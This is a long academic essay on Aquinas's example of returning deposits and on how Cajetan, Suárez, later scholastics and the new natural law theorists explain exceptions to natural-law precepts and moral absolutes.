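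### Cajetan on laws that fail because they are general

Cajetan, an Italian Dominican cardinal who died in 1534, wrote one of the most influential commentaries on the *Summa*. He places the failure in the law. In his commentary on question 120, which Rodríguez Luño quotes at length, he defines equity as the directing of law where it fails because it is universal.

Cajetan divides the written laws of a community into two groups. Some hold only because a lawmaker made them. Others state what is already right by nature, and he says positive law points these out more than it establishes them. Within the second group, he holds that the laws against lying and adultery are true in every case, so equity never applies to them. The law that people must return deposits is right for the most part, but following it would sometimes be unjust. Where "the natural law of deposits" fails, he says, people need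 the virtue of equity to direct them.

Aquinas never said outright that equity applies to natural law. Rodríguez Luño thinks that Cajetan differs from Aquinas only in wording. He reads Cajetan as saying that positive laws expressing natural justice can fail because of their human wording. Suárez took Cajetan to be applying equity to the natural precept itself, and rejected the idea. Cajetan starts from written law, which supports Rodríguez Luño's reading. But it would be odd for Cajetan to write that the natural law of deposits fails if he meant only that legislators had worded it too broadly.

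Cajetan also limits the exceptions more carefully than Aquinas does. A law fails "negatively" in a case where the reason for it has lapsed but following it would do no wrong. It fails "contrarily" where following it would be wrong, as when the depositor means to attack the country. Only a contrary failure calls for equity, and people must still obey a law that fails negatively. Suppose the deposit is a cracked pot that the owner will throw away as soon as he gets it home. Returning it does him no good, so it fails to serve the purpose of property, but it does no harm and does not work against that purpose. Cajetan's rule therefore requires the keeper to return it. A keeper who had learned from González only that returning things serves human good might have thought himself free to keep the pot.

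One of Cajetan's arguments for the distinction is a reduction to absurdity. If a lapsed reason were enough to justify an exception, fornication would sometimes be fair, and many other crimes would sometimes be just and holy. He concedes that Aquinas's reasons against fornication may be wholly absent in some cases, yet insists that it is never permissible. Rodríguez Luño thinks that Cajetan saw the problem well but solved it badly, and that he still treats moral law as a means to good results, like traffic law. Rodríguez Luño argues that driving through a red light in Rome on an August Sunday, with a clear view and nobody about, is not contrary to reason, but fornication violates something that the virtue of temperance requires in itself. The deposit precept is harder to classify than either of his examples. Like the traffic light, it serves a purpose that can lapse. But unlike the driver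 on the empty street, a keeper who breaks the precept without good reason wrongs a particular person.

### How much weight the rules keep

Recent Thomists who put the virtues at the centre of Aquinas's ethics agree that the keeper needs prudence but differ over what the precept contributes. Part of the dispute is about how to read the *Summa*, because many scholars, as Daniel Westberg notes, have objected to excerpting the questions on law from the rest of the work.

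Daniel Mark Nelson's *The Priority of Prudence* (1992) gives rules the smallest role. Nelson wants to revive an ethics of the four cardinal virtues (courage, temperance, justice and prudence), and his main source is Aquinas, whom most readers know as the leading theorist of natural law. He reconciles virtue ethics with natural law by using natural law to explain why human beings can reason about what is good. It provides little or no information about what they should do, and for that they depend on prudence.

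Article 4 poses a difficulty for Nelson's position, because Aquinas says there that a definite instruction follows from the principle of acting according to reason, and that it is right in most cases. In an ordinary case, even a keeper without much wisdom knows what to do because he knows the precept. Nelson's position also makes it difficult to say what standard a prudent judgment must meet. On González's view, a keeper can justify refusing to return a deposit by appealing to the purpose of property. But if facts about human needs and institutions give no guidance on how to act, it is hard to distinguish a prudent refusal from one that is merely confident.

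Pamela Hall (1992), in *Towards a Narrative Understanding of Thomistic Natural Law*, also thinks that readers have put too much emphasis on natural law by itself, but she wants to join it to prudence without demoting it. She writes that an account of natural law that neglects practical wisdom "simply falls into incoherence". The deposit example suggests one way this could happen. If an invader asked for his deposit back, a keeper who had only precepts would be required to act according to reason and also to return the deposit, which would be unreasonable, and he would have nothing to help him choose.

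In her later book, *Narrative and the Natural Law*, Hall argues that people discover natural law gradually, as individuals and as communities, through practical reasoning and long experience. If she is right, a community would have learned to return deposits by living with honest and dishonest keepers, and would learn the exceptions the same way. *Ethics and the Turn to Narrative*, which quotes Aquinas's line about rules failing more often in particular cases, adds that people can learn some of this prudence secondhand.

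In *Narrative, Casuistry, and the Function of Conscience in Thomas Aquinas*, Stephen Chanderbhan (2016) applies the idea to hard cases. People must use conscience to settle which general principles bear on a particular case, and he proposes that they consider the case as a story or part of one. This advice suits the keeper of the sword, because a sane owner and a mad one would ask for it back in much the same way, and the keeper may need to know what the owner did recently to tell the difference.

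Robert Koons, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, gives general rules a larger role. His *Natural Law, the Moral Imagination, and Prudent Exceptions* quotes the deposit passage in full and uses it to defend what he calls moderate generalism, which requires only that every moral judgment refer to at least one general principle. He rejects extreme generalism, the thesis that moral judgments follow from general principles by logic alone. He argues that a good action is always good for some reason, such as helping a friend or meeting a need, and that any other action that did the same would be good in that respect. So a keeper who refuses to return a sword to an invader must have a reason that would also count for other keepers with other swords.

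Koons thinks that all rules requiring something specific, such as "pay your debts", have exceptions. He compares them to the lead ruler that Aristotle says builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. No algorithm identifies the exceptions, and a person needs *gnome* to notice them. But he thinks a few prohibitions have no exceptions, including those on adultery and on intentionally killing the innocent.

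Of these positions, Koons's fits article 4 best. In his account, the precept guides the keeper, as it does in Aquinas's text, but the keeper still needs prudence. The prudent keeper can also defend his decision, because other people can examine a reason that would count for other keepers.

### Whether prudence can excuse anything

Critics can reply that "ask the prudent person" is no test at all, because it defines a prudent person as someone who judges such cases well, and good judgment as what a prudent person would decide. The keeper also has an interest in the outcome. A man who has grown fond of a sword left with him will find it easy to believe that its owner has become unstable, and he can call his refusal to return it prudence. His neighbours have no rule they can use to show that he is wrong. They may not be reliable judges either, just as Caesar's Germans were not reliable judges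 of banditry.

González sets three limits on the keeper's discretion. The keeper must have well-grounded reasons for refusing, must still intend to return the goods, and may not do anything that is always unjust.

Well-grounded reasons are ones the keeper could give to a third person, such as that the owner attacked his brother yesterday or has troops camped outside the walls. Aquinas and Cajetan both demand something similar for equity. Cajetan restricts it to cases where the law clearly fails, and he warns people who are "wise in their own eyes" against deciding that a divine law does not bind them and calling this *epikeia*. Aquinas discusses human laws in question 96, article 6, using the example of a city that must keep its gates shut in a siege. If defenders are outside with the enemy behind them, the guards should open the gates. But only those in authority may decide what is useful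 to the city, unless the danger is too sudden to consult them. Rodríguez Luño thinks Aquinas saw that a legal system could not survive if every citizen set laws aside based on a private idea of the common good.

Other people can partly tell whether a keeper still intends to return the goods. If he does, he looks after the sword, does not sell or wear it, admits that he has it, and gives it back when the owner recovers. A man who has grown fond of the sword will probably fail to do at least one of these things. This limit on keeping the goods follows Aquinas's own ban, in question 62, on appropriating them.

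The third limit is that the keeper may hide the sword to prevent the harm, but he may not murder its owner. The example's history is some evidence that Aquinas wanted such a limit. His teacher Albert the Great took three illustrations of equity from a Greek commentary on Aristotle, which he attributed to Michael of Ephesus. The first two are the madman's sword and the foreigner on the city wall. In the third, a man commits adultery with a tyrant's wife to get close enough to kill him. Albert hesitated over the adultery case and suggested that the commentator might be speaking only from a civic point of view. Aquinas used the first two illustrations but rejected the third, on the ground that nobody should commit adultery for any benefit.

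Together the limits answer the charge that prudence may excuse anything, but they do not supply the test that the critics asked for. Two honest keepers might each hold money for a depositor who wants it back to pay for a lawsuit that will ruin a neighbour. Both keepers know the same facts, both mean to return the money eventually, and neither is contemplating murder. If one returns the money now and the other refuses, González's limits do not determine which of them is right.

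Her defenders can say that rules do not remove the need for judgment either. Even if a rule has a clause about madness, someone has to decide whether an owner is mad. Koons makes this point about prohibitions without exceptions, such as "Never intentionally kill the innocent". People still need judgment to say who is innocent, and he thinks that no formula will do it for them. The reply is fair, but a clause about madness leaves a keeper less room for judgment than the words "gravely harmful", and a critic may care about how much room there is.

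Another of Koons's examples shows how much a strict rule can leave to judgment. He accepts an absolute ban on lying and considers a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Koons argues that a false answer is not a lie, because nobody can deceive a person who is incapable of believing the truth. The relevant truth, on his account, is that a fellow human being who does not deserve to die is in that place, and someone set on murder cannot take that in. But the murderer understands what "he is in the cellar" means. Koons seems to have first decided that the answer was permissible and then adjusted the definition of lying to fit, which is what critics of the appeal to prudence fear, even though his rule officially has no exceptions.

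Some keepers do not trust their own judgment. Aristotle thought young people could not have practical wisdom, because it takes experience, so there must be many such keepers. In question 96 Aquinas tells people in doubt about a human law to follow its words or consult a superior. For a keeper this would mean returning the goods or asking someone wiser. But in question 62 he says the keeper should hold on to them if returning them appears gravely harmful, and a young keeper may be unsure whether it appears so. If the owner is merely drunk and shouting, waiting until morning does the owner very little harm, and the keeper can use the time to ask.

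## The second view: the full precept has no exceptions

Francisco Suárez thought that people who find an exception to the deposit precept have confused the precept with its wording. In *De legibus* (*On Laws*, 1612), he argues that the precept of right reason, meaning reason that judges correctly, is to return deposits only under the conditions that justice and charity require. People shorten this to "return deposits" when they speak. If a madman asks for his sword, only the shortened version wrongly requires returning it.

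Suárez (1548–1617) was a Jesuit from Granada. In his introduction to Suárez's *Selections from Three Works* (2015), Thomas Pink writes that *De legibus* grew out of a course on law that Suárez gave at Coimbra. Pink places him in the "second scholastic", a revival of Catholic school theology centred on the study of Aquinas. Suárez therefore had to explain why Aquinas wrote that natural law can change in a few cases. Cabral and Mateus report that in book II, chapter 13, Suárez says Aristotle and Aquinas were speaking loosely. He argues that natural law is unwritten and that people carry it in their minds in general, imprecise words. When the words do not fit a case, people suppose that the law has changed. He adds that in some circumstances the precept about deposits not only releases the keeper from returning the goods but obliges him to keep them.

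He borrows a comparison from Augustine. Doctors prescribe one thing for the sick and another for the healthy, but the rules of medicine stay the same. Similarly, a complete precept about deposits would require the keeper of a sword to return it if the owner is sane and to wait if he is mad.

This view removes a difficulty in article 4, where a principle that is always true seems to lead to a conclusion that is sometimes false. If the real conclusion is "return deposits under the conditions that justice and charity require", it can follow strictly from "act according to reason" and also always be true. But then Aquinas's "for the most part" describes only the way people talk, although he presents it as a difference between practical and theoretical reason.

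### Interpretation and epikeia

In chapter 16, Suárez asks whether *epikeia*, or equity, applies to natural law. Cajetan had used the deposit example to argue that people sometimes need it there. Suárez replies by distinguishing equity from interpretation, a distinction García-Huidobro examines in detail. He says epikeia is only one kind of interpretation. If a statute leaves unclear whether it forbids a certain contract or makes it void, a judge who settles the question interprets the statute without correcting it. Epikeia applies when a statute's meaning is clear and its words cover the case, but following it there would be unjust. The judge then corrects the statute. Caprara (2018) credits Suárez with separating epikeia from similar notions that earlier scholars had confused with it.

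Natural precepts often need interpretation. According to Suárez, for example, "Do not kill" forbids killing on private authority when it is deliberate or an act of aggression, but not a lawful execution or prudent self-defence. To interpret a precept, people must also study actions themselves, to learn in what circumstances they are good or bad. God and the angels do not need to, because they see directly what each precept covers.

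On this account, a keeper who withholds the madman's sword has understood the precept about deposits, not corrected it. Suárez argues that nobody could correct it, because natural law consists in right reason, and reason that departs from the truth is no longer right. Albert the Great had taken a similar position. Rodríguez Luño reports that Albert ranked equity above legal justice but not above what is right by nature.

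The argument is valid, but it depends on what "natural law" means. If it means only what someone reasoning correctly would conclude from all the circumstances, then natural law cannot go wrong. But "return what you hold in trust" is then only shorthand for a precept of natural law, not a precept itself.

Suárez does allow epikeia where legislators have written a natural precept into law, which is one way to make sense of Aquinas's use of deposits in question 120.

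Suárez also thinks that the two kinds of law call for different inquiries. Suppose a town forbids people to carry weapons at night, and someone in urgent danger has no time to ask for permission. Going armed is not bad in itself, so he may reasonably ask what the lawmaker would have wanted. Suárez sees no place for that question in natural law, where the reason for a prohibition lies in the nature of the act. He holds this even though he also thinks that natural law obliges people only because God commands it. As Pink explains, Suárez thought that God's will creates the obligation, while human rational nature determines its content. So the keeper has to consider what kind of act handing the sword to a madman would be, rather than guess what God would have said about the case.

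### Change of matter

The matter of a precept is the kind of act or situation it governs. If a lender turns a loan into a gift, the borrower no longer has to repay it. The precept about debts still holds without exception, but there is no longer a debt. Suárez calls this a change of matter, and he thinks it explains every case in which a natural precept seems to lapse. He says that what is right by nature consists in a fit between two terms. It cannot fail unless one of them changes, and then the precept has nothing to govern.

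The sword is still there, however, and still belongs to the madman, so it is less obvious what has changed. García-Huidobro answers that the precept requires the keeper to return the goods to their rightful owner, and that a rightful owner must be acting as an owner as well as holding the title. On this reading, someone who wants his weapons back to do a wrong, or who has lost the use of reason, is not coming forward as their rightful owner. His legal position has changed, and he cannot claim what people owed him before.

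Under the gloss, the depositor keeps his title and loses only his claim to have the goods now. The gloss also describes the madman and the traitor in the same terms, which Aquinas's talk of a corrupt will did not quite do. But it seems to cover too many cases. People often want their money for something unjust, such as bribing a clerk, and it would be odd if they all stopped acting as owners and every keeper had to judge his depositors' plans. It also misses some cases where the keeper should not return the goods. If plague has broken out in the keeper's house, a good man who wants his blankets back on a cold night is still acting as their owner in every respect.

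Suárez does not count every change in the situation as a change of matter. The change must be intrinsic to the act, altering what kind of act it is. An outside purpose or need is not enough. His example is lying, which he thinks is so bad in itself that no need could make it permissible. Yet if an armed man at the door gives the keeper a reason not to return his sword, he might seem to give the keeper a reason to lie to him as well. Suárez answers that a lie is bad because of its object alone, while killing, taking things and keeping deposits are bad only when they concern certain matter or are done in a certain way. This would explain the difference, but before he can use the distinction, he has to know that lying belongs in one group and keeping deposits in the other. Someone who thought that lying was bad only in some circumstances could describe the lie to the armed man as another change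 of matter.

Suárez extends the idea a long way in a case about marriage. He imagines that the human race will die out unless a brother and sister have children. He thinks their marriage, which would normally be wrong, would then be right. He first suggests that the ban on such marriages may not strictly belong to natural law. But even if it does, he says, marriage exists to preserve the species, so the need to preserve it is intrinsic to the act and changes the matter.

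García-Huidobro is not persuaded. He agrees that marriage is for the survival of the species, but the biological harm of such unions makes him doubt that this one could be as suitable to human nature as Suárez says. He thinks the pair should accept that the end has come. Both men use the idea of a change of matter, but they reach opposite conclusions. A keeper who asks whether the matter has changed may therefore face the same difficulty as one who asks whether to return the goods.

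### "Return it" and "do not keep it"

Suárez next distinguishes affirmative from negative precepts. "Return what you hold in trust" is affirmative, so it does not require action at every moment. García-Huidobro compares it to a teacher's duty to study, which does not require giving up food and sleep. Suárez says that the deposit precept binds only when the keeper can return the goods "without harm or offence to another", so it does not yet bind the keeper of the madman's sword. This agrees with Aquinas in question 62, where the keeper holds the goods and returns them later.

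But if the madman never recovers, the person keeping his sword will hold it for as long as the madman lives, and it is a little strained to say that he was only waiting for a suitable moment.

One can also state the duty negatively, as "do not keep another person's deposit". A negative precept binds at every moment, so the keeper can no longer appeal to timing. Suárez therefore makes the condition part of the prohibited act. The precept forbids keeping a deposit unreasonably, by which he means without a pressing cause. He likewise treats theft as taking what belongs to another against the owner's *reasonable* will. A starving man who takes bread does not steal it, because in extreme need all things are common and no reasonable owner would object.

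If rewording alone can turn the precept from affirmative to negative, its affirmative form cannot be the whole reason it appears to fail. The wording does affect how much the keeper learns from the precept. He can often find out whether returning the sword will hurt somebody, but he has to settle the moral question before he can tell whether he is keeping it unreasonably.

### Five fingers and Aristotle

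Suárez uses Aquinas's example of the anatomist and the five fingers to support the opposite conclusion. He says the scientific conclusion is that people have five fingers if the natural causes are in place and nothing impedes them, not that everyone has five fingers without qualification. The qualified claim never fails, and if it could, it would not be a scientific conclusion. He thinks that right reason likewise judges an act together with the circumstances in which its judgment never fails, because otherwise the judgment would not be true and could not express a precept of natural law.

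García-Huidobro worries that this takes Suárez far from Aristotle. At the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle warns readers not to expect mathematical exactness in ethics, and he later says that what is just by nature can vary. On his account, a practical judgment can fail in some case without being false.

García-Huidobro looks for a more charitable reading. Suárez may mean only that equity is out of place here because reason is already judging a single case, so there is no general rule for the case to be an exception to. García-Huidobro recognizes that this cannot be quite right, because Suárez does not equate natural law with the verdicts of individual conscience and thinks a precept can include the circumstances and still be universal. Or Suárez may mean only negative precepts against acts that are bad in themselves, which Aristotle also thought had no exceptions. This fits Suárez's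 remarks on theft and murder, but it does not cover "return what you hold in trust".

The last possible reading comes from the example of the fingers. "The circumstances in which it never fails" may mean normal conditions. Suárez would then be saying that keepers must return deposits when conditions are normal, which García-Huidobro considers fully Aristotelian. This reading also brings Suárez very close to the first view. A keeper would get the same guidance from "deposits should normally be returned" as from "deposits should always be returned if conditions are normal", and he couldn't learn from either rule which conditions are normal.

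### De Soto and the later scholastics

Domingo de Soto (1494–1560), a Dominican who wrote after Aquinas and before Suárez, helped found the School of Salamanca, a group of Spanish theologians who revived Aquinas's thought. His treatise *De iustitia et iure* (*On Justice and Right*, 1553–54), which Cabral and Mateus describe, repeats the argument of article 4 almost unchanged.

On the question of change, however, de Soto says that it lies less in the law than in the things themselves. When things change, a truth arises that is contrary to the general one. He still holds, with Aquinas, that the conclusions fall short, but his explanation is nearly the one Suárez would give sixty years later. He does not add that there is a fuller conclusion that never falls short. He also says that only particular ways of carrying out justice can vary, not the order of justice itself. Returning goods on demand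 could be one of these ways, and a keeper who locks up a traitor's money could be serving the same justice in another.

Cabral and Mateus think Suárez allows less change in natural law than Aquinas or de Soto did. They see this as an early sign of the modern preference for written law that covers every possibility over law that leaves officials some discretion. His method does tend toward such written law, since it treats every apparent exception as part of a law that people have not yet stated in full. But he did not write a code covering every possible case for deposits.

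Some later scholastics adopted his solution. Garcia (1962), in *Thomist Natural Law*, was replying to an article whose title asked whether natural law was an unchanging standard. He thought that for both Aquinas and Suárez it was. In Garcia's version of the example, the deposit is a gun, and the depositor comes back drunk or insane, or plans to use it for suicide or murder. Garcia calls "deposits should be returned" an "incomplete and abbreviated expression" of the natural law, one that presupposes ordinary conditions. He says Aquinas is referring to such abbreviations when he speaks of the law as changing. As evidence, he cites Aquinas's statement that the Ten Commandments are unchangeable as regards the essence of justice. But the deposit precept is not one of the Ten Commandments, and in Aquinas's commentary on Aristotle it seems to be among the things that merely follow from the essence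 of justice, and those can change.

Another scholastic explanation starts from Aquinas's remark in question 57 that human nature is changeable. It holds that a few secondary precepts cease to apply when human nature sinks below its proper level, and that people can observe the whole of natural law once Christianity raises human nature again. The exceptions therefore come from human beings rather than from human language, as Suárez thought. This explanation fits the case of the traitor, but again it does not explain the infected blankets, which Suárez's condition about harm to others easily covers.

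### Whether the conditions leave anything to follow

The main objection to Suárez concerns the phrase "the conditions that justice and charity require". If he doesn't specify these conditions, the full precept is "return deposits when it is just and charitable to return them". No case could count against this, because anyone who shows that returning a deposit would be unjust also shows that the precept does not require it. But the precept is little help to a keeper whose depositor wants money for a lawsuit that will ruin a neighbour, because the keeper must know whether returning the money would be just before he can apply it.

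One can protect any rule this way, even a bad one. "Never return a deposit, except when justice and charity require it" has no exceptions either, and it agrees with Suárez's precept in every case where justice and charity settle the matter. But nobody would teach it to children, because keepers usually ought to return what they hold. To explain why "return it" is the precept and "keep it" is the exception, Suárez needs to say what is right in ordinary cases, as Aquinas had already done with "for the most part".

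Suárez could instead spell out the conditions. Garcia quotes a model for this from the theologian Francis Connell, who expands "Thou shalt not kill" into a ban on directly killing an innocent person without special divine authorization. People may disagree about who is innocent, but the longer version is still informative. Neither Garcia nor Suárez states the rule about deposits as completely. Garcia gives a few examples and appeals to ordinary conditions.

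Suárez comes closest when he says that the keeper must be able to return the goods without harm or offence to another. This condition covers the sword, the traitor's money and the blankets. But suppose a merchant wants his money back to open a shop, and his lower prices will take half of a rival's trade. The rival will suffer harm, but the keeper must still return the money. Suárez could answer that he means wrongful harm, but then the condition again depends on a moral word, and the keeper has to decide what counts as wrongful. He could restrict it to grave harm, as Aquinas does in question 62, but losing half one's trade is grave enough. So he needs a longer list of conditions, and it is unclear whether anyone could complete it.

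His best defence is probably that a precept can be true even if nobody can state it in full. He already holds that God and the angels see what each precept covers, while human beings have to interpret it. There may well be a fact about which deposits keepers should return, just as there is a fact about which sick people a drug would help, although no doctor could list them all. On this defence the full precept has no exceptions, but a human keeper cannot consult it. In a case nobody has described to him, he needs the same prudence as a keeper who thinks the precept itself has failed.

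The two keepers would still draw different lessons about other precepts. If the deposit precept really fails in a few cases, someone who believes the ban on adultery never fails has to explain why the two precepts differ. Suárez does not have to explain this, because he thinks no natural precept fails once people understand it fully. But he still has to say which precepts people already state in full, such as the one against lying, and the deposit example does not help him do that.

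## The third view: new natural lawyers on fairness and moral absolutes

Suárez needed a way to tell which precepts people already state in full, and a group of Catholic philosophers in the later twentieth century tried to supply one. Their school, new natural law theory, grew out of *The First Principle of Practical Reason* (1965), a paper on article 2 of question 94 by the American philosopher Germain Grisez. Grisez rejected a common picture of natural law in which people find the command "do good and avoid evil" in their conscience and then check whether each action fits human nature. He, the Australian legal philosopher John Finnis and the philosopher Joseph Boyle start instead from basic goods, which people grasp as worth pursuing for their own sake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Aquinas' Moral, Political, and Legal Philosophy*, Finnis finds six of them in Aquinas: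 life, marriage and the raising of children, knowledge, fellowship, practical reasonableness, and a fitting relationship with God.

People can grasp these goods and still behave badly, as a bandit does who values his life and his friends. The school therefore adds moral principles to guide people's choices among goods. In Finnis's reading of Aquinas, the highest is to love one's neighbour as oneself, and the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would wish others to treat them, follows from it at once. Grisez's highest principle is close to this: people should choose only in ways compatible with the fulfilment of all persons and communities. He divides it into eight "modes of responsibility", which he lists in a 1987 memorandum, *The Derivation of the Modes of Responsibility and Moral Absolutes*. Each excludes a way in which feelings can make a choice unreasonable. The fifth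 is fairness, which means that nobody should prefer one person to another just because of different feelings about them. The eighth forbids destroying, damaging or impeding one instance of a basic good for the sake of another.

### Deriving the deposit precept

Finnis regrets that Aquinas never shows how such principles lead to definite precepts. In Article 4, for example, Aquinas goes straight from "act according to reason" to "return deposits". The moral theologian William E. May, who often worked with the school, supplies the missing step in *The Teaching of Theologians from St. Thomas Aquinas until Vatican Council II*. He says that people must return what they have borrowed because of fairness, or the Golden Rule, which he counts among Aquinas's common principles. He says the same principle can at times require them not to return it "here and now", as in the case of the man who would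 attack his country.

May gives this derivation in a few sentences. Grisez's *Christian Moral Principles* (1983) has a fuller one for promises, and its steps carry over to deposits:

1. A kind of act is good if it serves a basic good and involves no willing that a mode of responsibility excludes.
2. It is obligatory if, in addition, a mode excludes the alternative. Feeding a hungry person is good but not obligatory in this sense, since someone who does not do it may be doing something else that is good.
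3. Keeping promises serves harmony between people. A promise leads someone to expect something, and people could not cooperate if they never met such expectations.
4. Someone who keeps promises only when it is convenient favours himself, and the fifth mode excludes this.
5. Keeping promises is therefore obligatory.

Someone who agrees to keep a sword for its owner likewise leads the owner to expect it back. If he returns it only when he has no use for it himself, he follows a rule he would resent if someone else were keeping his goods.

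Grisez explains the exceptions to promises with the example of someone who promises to go sailing with a friend but wakes up that morning with what seems to be appendicitis. Normally it would be unfair to break the promise, because he wants other people to keep theirs. But no reasonable friend would want him to come in that condition, so fairness does not require it. *Christian Moral Principles* calls this "further specification". The choice has a feature that the simple rule about promises left out, and the principle behind that rule yields a more specific one for the new case.

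The appeal to fairness works very well for the madman, who while sane would have wanted the keeper to hold on to the sword if he ever lost his reason. It also works for the blankets in the plague house, because their owner would not want them if he knew about the infection. It even works for the case that was difficult for Suárez, in which a merchant's new shop will take half of a rival's trade. The rival would expect his own keeper to return money for the same purpose, so he cannot fairly object.

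The invader is a harder case, because he does want his money. If the keeper imagines himself in the invader's place, the Golden Rule seems to require him to hand it over. Finnis has an answer in his discussion of virtue, where he says that people can apply the Golden Rule soundly only if their wishes are those of someone who understands the situation and whose desires are not corrupt. The invader's wish to sack the town would then not count. But the keeper would have to know that the wish was corrupt before he applied the rule, though the rule was supposed to help him find out what was right.

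Grisez's fifth mode suggests a better answer, since it concerns everyone whom the choice affects. Returning the money would affect the townspeople very badly. A keeper who returned it because the depositor was an old friend would be preferring him to them on the basis of feeling. The keeper can see this by remembering that the choice affects others besides the invader, without having to correct the invader's wishes.

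### Specifying a rule without weighing the results

The school insists that this reasoning is different from adding up harms and benefits, though it may sound similar. Its main opponents among Catholic theologians were the proportionalists, who hold that people should choose the option with the best proportion of good to evil. Lawler, Boyle and May reply in *Making Good Moral Choices* that nobody can make this comparison, because human goods have no common measure. There is no fact, for example, about how much friendship would make up for a given loss of health. They think people who claim to have weighed such goods have decided beforehand how much each will count.

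*Christian Moral Principles* gives the example of a German doctor who refused to obey a Nazi decree to kill innocent people. The doctor might well have said that disobeying the authorities was the lesser evil. Grisez thinks this would be misleading, because disobedience was not an evil in that case. The eighth mode ruled out the killing, and the rule about obeying authorities had to give way. Similarly, a keeper who refuses to return an invader's money would be doing something good, not choosing the lesser of two wrongs. This agrees with Viola's remark that such a keeper makes no exception to natural law.

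Koons, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, finds some truth in the claim that goods have no common measure, but also "a substantial danger of overstatement". The deposit case gives some reason to agree with him, since a keeper cannot follow Aquinas's advice in question 62 unless he can tell grave harms from slight ones. The school could reply that the keeper should ask what he would accept if he were the owner or the possible victim. That is a sensible question, but he will find it hard to answer without some idea of how bad a delay would be for the owner compared with a wound for the victim.

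### Affirmative precepts and their occasions

Finnis explains more generally why a precept like the one about deposits must have exceptions, using the distinction between affirmative and negative precepts that Aquinas and Suárez had also used. In a passage from *On Evil* that Feser (2025) quotes, Aquinas applies it to sins of omission, saying that someone who fails to do what an affirmative precept requires sins only if the occasion called for it.

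For Finnis, the occasion depends on suitable circumstances as well as timing. So the keeper of a madman's sword need not be waiting for the right moment to return it, as he seemed to be for Suárez. The precept is in force, but circumstances in which it requires him to hand over the sword may never arise.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Finnis also argues that only negative precepts can be without exception. If affirmative ones could be, people would sometimes have two duties they could not both carry out. A keeper might have exceptionless duties to return deposits and to protect his town, and when an invader came for his deposit, the keeper would do wrong whatever he did. Finnis follows Aquinas in holding that this can happen only to someone already at fault, because morality is what full reasonableness requires, and demanding the impossible cannot be fully reasonable.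 A keeper who has gambled away one depositor's money and can repay him only with another's, for example, will wrong one of them, but only because of what he did earlier. Prohibitions do not create the same difficulty, since a person can obey any number of them at once by not doing what they forbid.

The argument doesn't quite show that every affirmative precept has exceptions. One such precept could be exceptionless if all the others gave way to it and it could never require something forbidden. "Return deposits" clearly fails the second condition, because a keeper might be able to return a sword only by killing an innocent man who was blocking the road.

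Finnis's distinction fits article 4 well, and it means that the failure of the deposit precept is not evidence that prohibitions fail too. A 1994 review in *The Thomist* notes that Finnis's aim in *Moral Absolutes* (1991) was to show that exceptionless norms exist, not to say how many there are. His examples include the norms against adultery, blasphemy and directly killing innocent people. He could accept that thousands of other precepts fail as the deposit precept does.

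### Negative precepts that fail

Both Finnis and Grisez say that a negative precept can have exceptions. *Christian Moral Principles* gives the example of the rule against drinking oneself into a stupor, which is sound but may rightly be broken by someone who must have a leg amputated where there is no other anaesthetic. The patient drinks as much as a drunkard, but he is trying to get through an operation, not giving in to a craving or escaping his problems. Grisez compares moral rules with rules of diet, only some of which have exceptions. Children should have milk unless they are allergic to it, and people should not swallow barium sulphate unless they need an X-ray of the stomach, but nobody should live on strychnine, whatever their condition.

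This helps with the negative version of the deposit precept, "do not keep another person's deposit", to which Suárez had to add the word "unreasonably". Grisez does not need that word, because he can treat the precept as one of the many prohibitions that have exceptions.

Grisez needs another way to identify the absolute rules, and he looks for it in how the act is described. If the description covers only outward behaviour, such as doing something that brings about a death, no absolute rule applies, since the behaviour might be an accident. If it already includes the moral verdict, as when "murder" means wrongful killing, the rule is absolute but gives little guidance. Grisez is interested in descriptions between these two, such as "getting rid of unwanted children by killing them". This description specifies enough about what the person is choosing to show, without including the verdict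 that the act is wrong, that the choice is against the good of life whatever the further details.

"Keeping another person's deposit" describes much less of the choice. A thief who locks a sword in a chest and a friend who locks it there until its owner recovers have both kept it, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart. Finnis says of actions in general that the same behaviour can make up very different human acts, depending on the person's reasons. The description "keeping another person's deposit" leaves those reasons out, so the rule about keeping deposits cannot be absolute.

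In the 1987 memorandum, Grisez writes that this explanation seems all right as far as it goes, but is not clear and "may be circular". He does not say why it may be circular. One possibility is that absolute rules are supposed to be those that no further detail could change, but we can only know that no detail could change a rule if we already know it is absolute.

On Grisez's new account, a choice is bad when desire, aversion or hostility leads a person to choose something, accept a side effect or fail to act, when a fully reasonable person would not have done so. A rule is then absolute and informative if every act that fits its description must involve such a fault, even though the description does not mention it. The rule against breaking promises does not meet this condition because, Grisez says, breaking a promise usually but not always means letting someone down for a bad reason.

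His example of slavery helps explain the keeper's position. He thinks selling people is always wrong because the seller treats them as property, but buying them is not always wrong, since someone might buy slaves to free them. Similarly, a keeper who withholds a sword need not be treating it as his own, because he may intend to give it back. If he sells it and spends the money, his act is much harder to describe innocently. In question 62, Aquinas likewise said that the keeper may hold on to the goods but not appropriate them.

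The new account also changes the meaning of "for the most part". In article 4, the precept usually holds because returning goods is usually harmless. In the memorandum, a rule against breaking promises usually holds because people who break them usually have bad motives. These explanations can give different results. In a town where every keeper was honest, keepers would refuse to return deposits only when they had a good reason, so withholding a deposit would never be wrong, although they would still have to return nearly everything. Grisez suggests that he and his colleagues should think more about practices such as promising, which already involve fairness, and deposits are another such practice.

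### Grisez's charge against Aquinas

In an appendix on article 4, Grisez rejects the reason Aquinas gives in that article as "fallacious", but he is less hostile to the conclusion. *Christian Moral Principles* grants that what Aquinas says can be true of most specific norms, which basic principles have to limit. It also points out that Aquinas treats some norms as exceptionless when he discusses particular subjects, such as killing the innocent or giving false evidence.

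That reason is the contrast, which Aquinas took from Aristotle's physics, between what is necessary and what is subject to chance. Grisez replies that actions are not like natural things in this respect:

1. People are responsible only for what they understand about what they are doing.
2. Everything that matters morally in an action must therefore be something that the person acting can understand.
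3. The features that make an event unique, such as the exact matter involved, are not part of what anyone understands in choosing it.
4. These unique features therefore make no moral difference.
5. Moral principles can fully cover what people do understand about their actions.

He concludes that Aquinas confused "the specificity of moral acts with the uniqueness of physical particulars". His example is a man who mistreats his dog Fido on a particular day because particular things have irritated him. Fido has traits that no science will ever study, but a complete ethics would cover every morally relevant feature of the man's act.

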